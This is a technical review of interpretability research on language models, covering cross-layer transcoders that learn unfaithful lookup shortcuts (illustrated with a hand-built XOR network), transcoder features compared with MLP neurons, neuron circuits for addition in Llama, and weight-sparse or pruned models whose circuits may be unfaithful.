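A CLT weakens this constraint, since a feature that reads an early layer can write directly to the output of a later one. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show what can go wrong. They wrote the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

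e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

When a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, both XORs are true. Then a − b = 2, which gives e = 1 and f = 0, and d − c = 2, which gives g = 0 and h = 1. The second layer receives 1 + 1 − 1, so i = 1. If we change c to 1, the second XOR becomes false and h falls to 0. The second layer then receives 1 − 1, so i = 0. The final answer therefore depends on an intermediate result from each pair.

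Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT used eight features in the first layer and none in the second, and still reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly.

The eight features act as a lookup table. Four correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true. Each of these writes the correct values of e, f, g and h to the first layer's output and the correct value of i to the second layer's output. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the unwanted contributions. One feature is active when the whole expression is true, and two or three are active when it is false.

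We can see why one step is enough by writing a simpler lookup for i alone. The feature

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

equals 1 on the input we just worked through and 0 on the other fifteen. Adding three similar features, one for each of the other true cases, gives the right value of i on every input without calculating e, f, g or h.

Lange and colleagues also trained a separate transcoder for each layer. These reproduced the outputs perfectly too, but the second layer's transcoder read only e, f, g and h, as the real layer does.

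### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

On the input with e = h = 1, a CLT that followed the original steps would need at least one active feature in each layer, while the lookup needs only one in total. The extra decoder that lets the lookup write to the second layer adds little overhead.

The usual CLT penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length √N. Writing to four layers instead of one doubles this length, whereas the lengths for four separate features would add up to 4. The tanh function reduces the penalty further for strongly active features. A CLT that keeps a fixed number of features active has no penalty for extra decoders.

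Shallow shortcuts can need many features. For n XORs joined by AND, such a lookup needs 2ⁿ features for the true cases, while the two-step method needs 2n + 1 neurons. With ten XORs, that is 1,024 features against 21 neurons. The penalty doesn't discourage large lookups, because it depends on how many features are active, not on how many are in the CLT's dictionary. Lookups should therefore be a problem mainly for computations with few enough cases to fit in the dictionary. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookups may be infeasible for more complicated computations, where the CLT would have to represent the intermediate steps.

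### Tests that catch the shortcut, and tests that miss it

All 16 of the CLT's outputs are correct, so measuring its accuracy can't reveal the missing step. Removing the second-layer neuron from the original network makes i disappear, which shows that i depends on that neuron even though the CLT has no active feature in that layer. But this doesn't rule out the arrangement that CLTs are meant to simplify, in which several layers contribute to the same feature without using one another's results. The second-layer neuron could, in principle, take its input directly from a, b, c and d.

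Blocking the connection between the layers shows that the CLT computes the answer differently from the original network. On the input with e = h = 1, we let the first layer run normally but set the values that the second layer reads from it to 0. The original second layer then receives −1 and gives i = 0. The CLT still predicts i = 1, because its first-layer features read the inputs and write the answer directly.

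Inhibiting a CLT feature in the original network may not reveal the error, depending on which layers the researcher changes. If we remove everything the active feature writes to both layers, e, h and i all become 0, as the CLT predicts. This agreement is automatic because the intervention itself sets i to 0. If we remove only what the feature writes to the first layer and let the original second layer recompute, i again falls to 0, but the CLT predicts that i will stay at 1. The choice of layers therefore also matters in the interventions on Haiku, where researchers often held the outputs of several layers fixed at once.

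*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) defends such interventions on the grounds that researchers measure their effects in the original model. If the replacement misrepresents the computation, some of the effects it predicts should fail to appear. This is a good reason to trust interventions more than output accuracy, but only if the two possible mechanisms would produce different results under the intervention.

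In a discussion of the work, one reader suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1, arguing that faithfulness depends on whether a replacement keeps working on new kinds of input. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should do so, but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two programs could multiply every pair of numbers correctly and still use different algorithms, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school.

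Whether the simpler four-feature lookup matches the original network depends on the new inputs. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original network gives e = 2 and i = 1, while the lookup gives 0. But the two always agree if all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, so a test on fractions such as 0.5 would not reveal that the lookup skips a step. The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained has different weights, so it could fail on other inputs.

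The reader replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model worked through a problem or recalled the answer. Lange and colleagues have this second kind of question in mind.

### Signs of shortcuts in language models

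For language models, the evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of single-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens and 10,000 features per layer. They trained the single-layer transcoders jointly and otherwise matched the CLT's setup. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The imbalance therefore seems to come from letting features write to later layers.

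They next compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, including memorised text, invented prompts and ordinary sentences. With single-layer transcoders, the contributions to the most likely next token built up steadily through the model. With a cross-layer transcoder, almost all of them came from the first two layers. The transcoders came from two different projects, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

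Neither result proves that the CLTs skip steps. A CLT is supposed to represent a persistent feature only once, where it first appears, which also moves activity towards the early layers. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such a feature can look identical to a shortcut.

The pattern is less extreme in a newer and larger model. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They allowed 360 active features per token and let the CLT decide how to divide them between the layers:

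| Layer | Average number of active features |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13.8 |
| 16 | 14.4 |
| 36 | 0.9 |

Layer 3 gets far more features than expected from its low reconstruction error, and the last layers get very few. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both to early features that write to later layers, which fits the account by Lange and colleagues. But the middle layers, whose MLP outputs are hardest to reproduce, get the most features. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of active features correlated at 0.85 with the error of a CLT that had to use ten features in every layer. Both the incentive to write ahead and the difficulty of reconstruction therefore affect how the CLT uses its features.

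### Two accounts of a software licence

The most concrete example from a real model uses the MIT licence, a widely copied software licence. Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder and got different explanations.

In the graph from single-layer transcoders, one group of features promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". Another group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in that form. Together, the two groups promote "sell". Words in the licence also connect directly to the "sell" features, and these connections may reflect memorisation. On this account, the model uses general grammar and adds a memorised correction.

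The CLT graph also has features that promote "sell", but they receive most of their input from features in the first two layers. Those early features either identify particular words or are active on almost any text. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense verb features. This graph suggests that the model just looks up the next word of a memorised text.

Lange and colleagues tested whether the verb features were specific to the licence by generating 20 other prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the verb-list prompts and in none of the controls. When they set the features to a negative multiple of their usual strength, the model changed "sell" to "selling". The same intervention on an invented licence made the model favour words like "publishing" and "licensing".

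These tests make it likely that the features represent something general about verb forms, and that changing them can change the answer. The tests don't prove that the model normally uses these features to predict "sell" in the licence, because an intervention can also activate a path that is usually inactive. Lange and colleagues say the CLT may be right here, and the other transcoders may show an intermediate step that the model doesn't take.

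Another reader similarly objected that the example shows only that the CLT missed a middle-layer feature. The reader also thought a one-layer CLT for the XOR network could be faithful, since a single MLP layer can compute the whole function. Lange replied that no one-step account can be faithful to a network that takes two steps, and that missing middle-layer features is exactly the problem, because the sparsity penalty encourages such omissions.

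Lange's reply is convincing for the XOR network. The CLT omits the second layer's features and attributes their effect to a direct path from the first layer, and blocking the connection in the original network shows that this path is wrong. The objection is stronger for the licence example. Comparable evidence there would require blocking the verb information before it reaches the later layers and finding that the model no longer predicts "sell".

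### Changing what the CLT pays for

Lange and colleagues think the most promising fix is to measure the length of each of a feature's decoders separately and add them up. Writing equally to N layers would then count as N instead of √N, so the penalty would no longer favor long-range features. Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 models, tried this and saw little change in how activity was spread across layers. The tanh function may be part of the reason. When its input is already 3, doubling it raises the penalty by only about 0.005, so a strongly active feature can write to more layers with almost no added penalty.

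Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would reduce the compute needed for training and rule out the longest shortcuts. It would not have helped with the XOR network, because the shortcut there runs from one layer to the next.

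## Thirteen transcoders compared with the neurons they replace

Nobody knows whether Gemma works out "sell" from grammar or recalls it from the licence, so Lange and colleagues had no known answer to check their two graphs against. The MLP layer's own neurons offer a partial check, because the layer computes its output with them. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski used this check on 13 published transcoders, two of them cross-layer, for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues had already found that neurons can give circuits about as small as SAE features do, which raised the question of what a transcoder adds.

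### Writing neurons as features

All these models have gated MLP layers, so Shabalin and Piotrowski split each neuron by sign into two features, which respond to the sum and the difference of its two input weight vectors. These directions come from the slope of the neuron's activation, σ(g)u. When g is large, σ(g) is close to g, and the slope with respect to the layer's input is roughly

u w_gate + g w_up

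The slope points along the sum or the difference only when g and u have similar sizes. When g = 6 and u = 1, for example, it points mostly along w_up. In a sample of 300 neurons from Gemma 3 4B, the average directions at high activations roughly matched the sum and the difference.

The positive feature writes along the neuron's output weights, and the negative one writes in the opposite direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski then keep only the k largest activations on each token, usually 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. This turns a layer of 10,240 neurons into a narrow transcoder with 20,480 features, without training.

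A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron. The cutoff is a cosine similarity of 0.6 in some tests and 0.7 in others. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so matches this close are very unlikely to occur by chance.

### How many features copy a neuron

Here is the share of all feature activations that come from neuron features in six of the transcoders:

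| Transcoder | Two-thirds of the way through (cutoff 0.6) | First half of layers (cutoff 0.7) | Second half of layers (cutoff 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B (cross-layer) | 49.3% | 43% | 35% |

In later layers, the activity of copied neurons often makes up about half of what a transcoder shows, though the share depends on the layer and the cutoff. Early layers usually have fewer neuron features, but their average share in these layers ranges from 10% to 46% across the 13 transcoders, and in two of them it is higher than in the later layers.

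Neuron features make up a much smaller part of the dictionary, such as 5.9% for Gemma 3 1B at the layer in the first column. They account for so many activations because they are active, on average, more than ten times as often as other features. This difference in frequency helps explain why an earlier result seems to disagree. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the decoders of a Gemma 2 2B transcoder with the neurons' output weights. Only 3.2% of the features had a similarity above 0.9 to any neuron, and 66% were below 0.3, but these percentages weight all features equally, however often they are active.

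For the unmatched features, Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether the transcoder had separated the neurons' mixed meanings into simpler parts or created features that the layer doesn't use.

### What the other features contribute to the slopes

One way to find out is to compare Jacobians, the matrices of slopes that describe how each output changes with each input. Olah proposed using them to train transcoders. Each active feature adds the product of its decoder and encoder vectors to the transcoder's Jacobian. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers.

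For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3 using all the features, about the same using only the neuron features, and about 0.05 using only the remaining features. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, the top-k neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

It may seem that this test is bound to favour copies of neurons, since the layer's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons. A small example suggests otherwise. Suppose two active neurons have perpendicular input weights and perpendicular output weights, all of length 1. If we use those weights as coordinates, the layer's Jacobian and the contributions of two possible features are:

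| | Matrix of slopes | Alignment with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| The layer | [1, 0; 0, 1] | 1 |
| A feature that copies the first neuron | [1, 0; 0, 0] | 0.71 |
| A feature that combines both neurons equally | [½, ½; ½, ½] | 0.71 |

A feature that combines neurons can therefore score as well as a copy, so the unmatched features' low score is evidence that they don't describe how the layer responds to small changes.

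Even the full transcoder's score of 0.3 is low, corresponding to an angle of about 73 degrees. Some of the mismatch could come from the weak channels that superposition creates, which Olah thinks a transcoder should leave out. But this mismatch would lower the scores of useful features too, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between 0.3 and 0.05.

Slopes also describe only the effects of tiny changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether the unmatched features predict the effects of larger interventions, which might give a different answer. Ameisen and colleagues did make larger interventions and found a similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but that number isn't comparable to Shabalin and Piotrowski's, because much of a change to the residual stream probably reaches the next layer without passing through the MLP.

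In a simpler test of the two cross-layer transcoders, the more of a feature's output went to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). This fits the concern that such features skip steps, but a feature that correctly summarised neurons in several layers might not resemble any one of them either.

### Training the same transcoder twice

If a feature reflects something in the model, it should reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B and looked for features whose encoder and decoder both had a close match in the other run.

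A TopK transcoder keeps a fixed number of features active, here 64. At a width of about 260,000 features, 89% of its neuron features reappeared, compared with about 3% of the others. Making the transcoder wider hardly helped. Of the features in a dictionary of 1 million, only about 22,000 reappeared, close to the 20,480 sign-split neurons in the layer.

The result depends heavily on the type of transcoder, though:

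| Transcoder, about 260,000 features | Neuron features | Features that reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, first training setup | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| TopK, second training setup | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| JumpReLU, second training setup | 13,000 | 67,000 |

At least 54,000 of the stable JumpReLU features are not neuron features. This exception matters because most of the 13 published transcoders use JumpReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't study what these features represent, so it is too early to dismiss all transcoder features that don't match a neuron.

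Many features in the TopK transcoders may not have learned much. After training, the encoders of unmatched features still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions, while those of neuron features had almost no similarity to theirs. Starting the encoders at neuron directions instead raised the share with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%. With 32 active features, this start left 20.9% of the output's variance unexplained, compared with 19.5% for the random start. Very different dictionaries can therefore imitate the layer about equally well, and the starting point partly determines which one training produces.

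Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second MLP to imitate an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B. It had the same design and width, so it could have copied the layer exactly, but it recovered only 72.6% of the neurons at the 0.7 cutoff. A version with an eighth as many neurons recovered 0.9%, yet still explained about 85% of the variance in the layer's output. Matching a layer's output is much easier than recovering its units, as Korznikov and colleagues also found.

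### Do neurons or transcoders make the better replacement?

Ameisen and colleagues had already compared transcoders and neurons as replacements for the MLP layers. For the neurons, they set every activation below a threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds. They found that both cross-layer and single-layer transcoders did substantially better than the neurons on all their metrics, but noted that graphs made of neurons could still be useful.

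Shabalin and Piotrowski first got the same result. In Gemma 3 4B, the top-k neurons reproduced the layer's output worse than a constant equal to its average would have. They then passed the neurons' combined output y through one trained linear map per layer:

ŷ = W y + b

The matrix W starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and training adjusts it to give a single matrix that is used for all inputs. For Gemma 3 4B, W has about 6.6 million entries per layer, around 0.5% of the number of weights in a transcoder with 262,000 features.

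After this correction, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did in several models. KL divergence measured the match. It is 0 when two models give every next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The neurons still reproduced the layer's output less accurately than the transcoders did.

These two results are compatible because later layers don't use every part of the output equally. Suppose a layer outputs (3, 4) and later layers use only the first number. A replacement that outputs (3, 0) leaves the prediction unchanged despite a squared error of 16, while one that outputs (1, 4) has a squared error of 4 but changes the number that later layers use. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

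The comparison somewhat favors the neurons. The linear map was trained directly to reduce both KL divergence and reconstruction error, whereas transcoder training usually targets only reconstruction and sparsity. Giving the transcoders the same extra training would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from this difference. The map also changes the directions in which the neurons write, so the corrected neurons are no longer exactly the model's own.

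Ameisen and colleagues' comparison may have been unfair in the other direction. In Qwen 3, the activation required for a neuron to rank among the top k grows about tenfold from early to late layers. A single threshold across all layers of a model like that would keep too few neurons in the early layers or too many in the late ones.

In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's transcoders for Gemma carried more of the influence from input to output than the top-k neurons did, and so left less to error terms. TopK transcoders had no such advantage over the neurons. The case for using neurons in circuit tracing is therefore stronger on faithfulness than on giving a complete graph with few units.

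### Where transcoders separate meanings better

Neurons are easiest to interpret when they are strongly active. In one test, a language model saw ten excerpts that activate each of two units, then had to say which unit a new excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations. Scores for both dropped when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations, but noticeably more for neurons.

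Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Transcoder features scored 0.79 and neurons 0.71 on an automatic interpretability test where 1 is perfect. Counting only the ten most active neurons on each token (the "top-k" neurons) raised the neuron score to 0.77. The test may not be very demanding, since neurons in a model with random weights scored 0.68. One of the researchers judged 50 units of each kind without knowing their source, and could interpret 27 transcoder features, 18 top-k neurons and 14 ordinary neurons. Most of the transcoder's advantage came from features for surface patterns, such as a particular word.

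Transcoders are better than neurons at finding specific word pairs, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best single unit for detecting each of 1,500 pairs, then checked whether the text that activates it most strongly contains the pair. It did in 75.6% of cases for Google's Gemma 3 4B transcoder and 0.0% for neurons. The result varies with training, since two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B scored 21.7% and 2.6%. The neurons also contain the information, since a classifier using eight of them could identify the pairs almost perfectly. But a transcoder can give a pair its own feature, which is much easier to read in a graph than a combination of neurons.

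A smaller case shows how a transcoder can combine neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active:

- one responds to "red" and also to "transparent"
- one responds to colour words in general
- one responds to similar-sounding words, such as "red" and "ted"

One TopK transcoder had two features whose strongest examples were all the word "red". One feature's decoder is roughly 0.68 times the first neuron's output direction plus 0.38 times the second's, with smaller amounts of two others. This mixture has a similarity of 0.85 to the decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The feature seems to use the colour neuron to exclude "transparent".

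Google's transcoder had no such feature in its graph for the same prompt, and one of its features repeated the mixture of "red" and "transparent". Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure whether the model itself represents "red" as the cleaner combination. Separating a neuron's meanings may not require a transcoder. For 50 neurons, an ordinary clustering method applied to the activations of the other neurons produced groups that a language model could tell apart 93% of the time, about the same as the best transcoder.

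These results leave out most of what happens at low activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski mainly studied strong activations on single tokens and have no method for interpreting combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons. If much of an MLP layer's computation depends on such combinations, neither the top-k neurons nor the neuron features will show it.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Addition in Llama 3.1 8B allows a more direct comparison, because researchers had already found a small group of neurons that does much of the computation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a 12-month cycle.

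Distributed alignment search, which Makelov and colleagues had tested on GPT-2 small, identified the MLP in layer 18. The answer to an addition problem appears in a 16-dimensional subspace of the residual stream just after that MLP. Feucht and colleagues chose the neurons whose output weights have more than 40% of their length within that subspace, compared with about 6% for a random direction. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons qualified.

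Setting those neurons to zero lowered addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero left accuracy at 86%. The kept neurons respond to sums in repeating patterns. Some have a pattern that repeats every 10, so they respond the same way to 4, 14 and 24, while others separate odd sums from even ones. Several patterns together identify the sum.

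The same neurons also handle questions about months, weekdays and hours. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the residual stream from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the hidden sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The mechanism is much closer to a general rule than to a circuit for one prompt.

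Shabalin and Piotrowski then applied the same 40% rule to transcoder features for that layer. In the widest published transcoder, 87 features qualified, and 63 of these closely matched one of the 28 neurons. Across a grid of addition problems, the 63 features also had activation patterns similar to those of their neurons, with an average correlation of 0.78. To test their effects, Shabalin and Piotrowski subtracted the features' contributions from the original layer's output:

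| What they removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The 63 features, subtracted at double strength | 43.7% |

The transcoder therefore largely reproduces the same addition mechanism. The role of the other 24 features is less clear. Removing them alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of incomplete training. But removing them together with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 points, so they must matter in this test. The model may still work with part of the sum's representation missing but fail once too much is gone, which would also explain why doubling the subtraction had such a large effect.

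### Groups of neurons on ordinary text

Addition could be a tidier case than most. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the same Llama model for groups of neurons without choosing the behaviours first. They used gradients to find the most influential neurons at the last token of each of 10 million prompts, grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often, and tested the groups on new prompts.

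A group of neurons passes if removing it substantially changes the model's prediction, but removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers does not. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". Removing the six changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Those layers contain 86,016 neurons, and removing all of them except these six and four that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts gave a divergence of 0.053.

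In a follow-up on 100 of these prompts, removing any one of the six had almost no effect because the others compensated.

Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They explained at least 12 layers at once on 3.3% of prompts. Among the groups that Shilov and colleagues classified, most complete common phrases or adjust the probability of particular words, and only 3.7% retrieve facts or compute something. The method considers only the last token and can miss neurons. When Shilov and colleagues tried the method's gradient scores on addition, the top 40 neurons in layer 18 included 17 of Feucht and colleagues' 28. The true coverage could therefore be higher, but so far small groups of neurons partly explain only a minority of ordinary predictions.

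### Mixture-of-experts models

All 13 transcoders are for dense models, which use every neuron in a layer on every token. Many of the best open models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs and a router selects a few of them for each token. Such layers can have far more neurons, with 131,584 in one layer of Qwen 3.5 35B. Splitting these by sign gives about as many features as a typical transcoder has in total, so even a perfect transcoder of that size might only copy the neurons.

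Shabalin and Piotrowski trained only one transcoder in the standard way on a mixture-of-experts layer, and it had copies of only about a quarter of the layer's neurons. In another mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B, the best individual neurons matched the word pairs in 20.1% of cases, compared with less than 1% in the dense models. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend not using transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, but their experiments on these models are preliminary. They didn't repeat the Jacobian test or the comparison between seeds, and they consider superposition within and across experts an open problem.

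## Models trained or rewritten to be easier to trace

The transcoders and neuron circuits described so far start from a model trained only to predict text. Researchers can also train a model so that its layers are easier to trace, or rewrite a trained model's weights as a sum of simpler parts. Both approaches test whether dense connections through an MLP layer are unavoidable.

### Training with most weights at zero

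Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again, because training still computed an update for it.

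Setting most weights to zero greatly shortens the slope formula. A neuron carries influence from one residual channel (a single coordinate of the stream) to another only if its weights to both channels are nonzero. A dense layer with 8,192 neurons has 8,192 such routes between any two channels. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the positions are random, the expected number of routes is about 0.008, so most pairs of channels have no connection through the layer. The remaining routes still pass through an activation function, so their slopes depend on the input.

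Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model predicts which of two tokens comes next, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Their nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. For each task, they trained an on/off mask over the nodes to minimise the task loss plus the number of nodes kept. They mean-ablated the other nodes, fixing each one at its average activation. The target loss was 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token.

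Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuits in both models consisted of raw neurons and channels, so the comparison doesn't show how large the dense model's circuits would be if researchers first divided it into learned features.

### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

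| Part of the model | Nodes | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the first MLP layer | 2 residual channels | One carries the token `("` and the other carries `('` |
| First MLP layer | 2 neurons | Combine the two channels |
| Outputs of that layer | 2 residual channels | One is positive for either quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one |
| Inputs to a later attention head | The same 2 channels, read again | Supply the key and the value |
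| Attention head | Key, value and query | The key marks where the quote is, the value carries its type, and the query is constant |
| Output of the head | 1 residual channel | Favours `")` or `')` |

Because the query is constant, only the key determines where the head attends. The key is high at the opening quote, so the head attends there rather than to the tokens in between, and copies the quote type to the end of the string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that the model fails without these connections.

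This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the attention channels to the rest of the network. The others may matter on other text. The head's output channel seems to have the same role throughout the training data, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But Gao and colleagues chose it as an especially clear example, and not all of their nodes are this consistent.

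A second circuit decides whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head triggers `]]` if the average is high enough. This average falls as the text gets longer. For example, two open brackets give 0.1 over 20 tokens but 0.02 over 100. The model should therefore close a very long nested list with `]` instead of `]]`, and it did. Gao and colleagues also made it close a flat list with `]]` by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment earlier in the code.

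These tests used the full model on inputs unlike those in the pruning task, so they are better evidence for the explanation than a low task loss. But the explanation took more work. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and for the bracket circuit they also removed redundant parts and rescaled two activations to compensate.

### The cost, and two ways to reduce it

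A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar capability, partly because of hardware. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the chip's more flexible circuits, which scattered weights usually require. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to match dense ones in efficiency.

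Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it less capable. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights makes it more capable and its circuits smaller. The researchers haven't managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP layer. The training loss penalised translation errors. It also penalised differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

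In one test, the prompt contained a double-quoted string. Gao and colleagues took the sparse model's channel for the type of quote, calculated how it would change if the quote were single, and used a bridge to apply that change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The bridges can find directions that control the dense model's answer, but the tests don't show that the dense model computes the type of quote by the same steps. As in the factual-recall experiments, a direction can change the answer through a path that the model doesn't normally use.

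Removing weights from a model after training (pruning) would take less compute than training a sparse model. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tests pruning in vision transformers. Removing 70% or 90% of the weights gave circuits with about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, roughly what we would expect if the circuits had lost weights at the same rate as the rest of the model. As a share of the surviving weights, the circuits were no smaller, and sometimes slightly larger. The models were much less sparse than OpenAI's, so the results don't rule out a benefit at 99.9% sparsity, but they suggest that sparsity helps mainly when it is imposed during training.

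### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, shows that pruning can mislead even in a sparse model. Its author trained three sparse models and one dense model on simple stories, each with two layers, and pruned them for three tasks:

| Task | Example, with the answer in bold |
|---|---|
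| Match a pronoun to a name | when leo ran to the beach, **he** |
| Match a pronoun to the first of two names | when rita was at the house, alex hugged **her** |
| Choose a question mark or a full stop | why do you want that key**?** |

OpenAI's main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. The author used zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation.

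But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsensical version of the pronoun task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right. On the real task, a circuit of about 10 nodes reached a similar loss. Training gave the model no reason to learn the nonsensical rule, so pruning must have built the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

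Even on the real tasks, the circuits worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the prompt to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes for that head, so the head attended to every token equally. The circuit still got the right answer because its value nodes were active almost only on names.

Some nodes also changed roles. In the pruned punctuation circuit, one MLP output is negative for questions and roughly zero otherwise, so it looks like a question detector. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence doesn't depend on whether the sentence is a question, so that label would be wrong there.

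The most serious differences appeared on new prompts. The prompts for pruning the two-name task always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. One full model was right on 89% of the mixed prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must mostly match the first name. The author pruned this model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of them gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they had learned the wrong rule.

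Normalisation explains part of the problem, as it did for self-repair. Pruning shrinks the final stream, so dividing by its size magnifies the signal the circuit still supplies. Holding the divisors at their original values made the circuits much larger. These larger circuits generalised better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

These results are about pruning, and the author says they have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. They also don't show that the string-closing circuit is wrong, because Gao and colleagues used mean ablation and examined that circuit's nodes in the full model. Their bracket circuit correctly predicted what the full model would do on new inputs, which is the kind of test that many of the two-name circuits failed.

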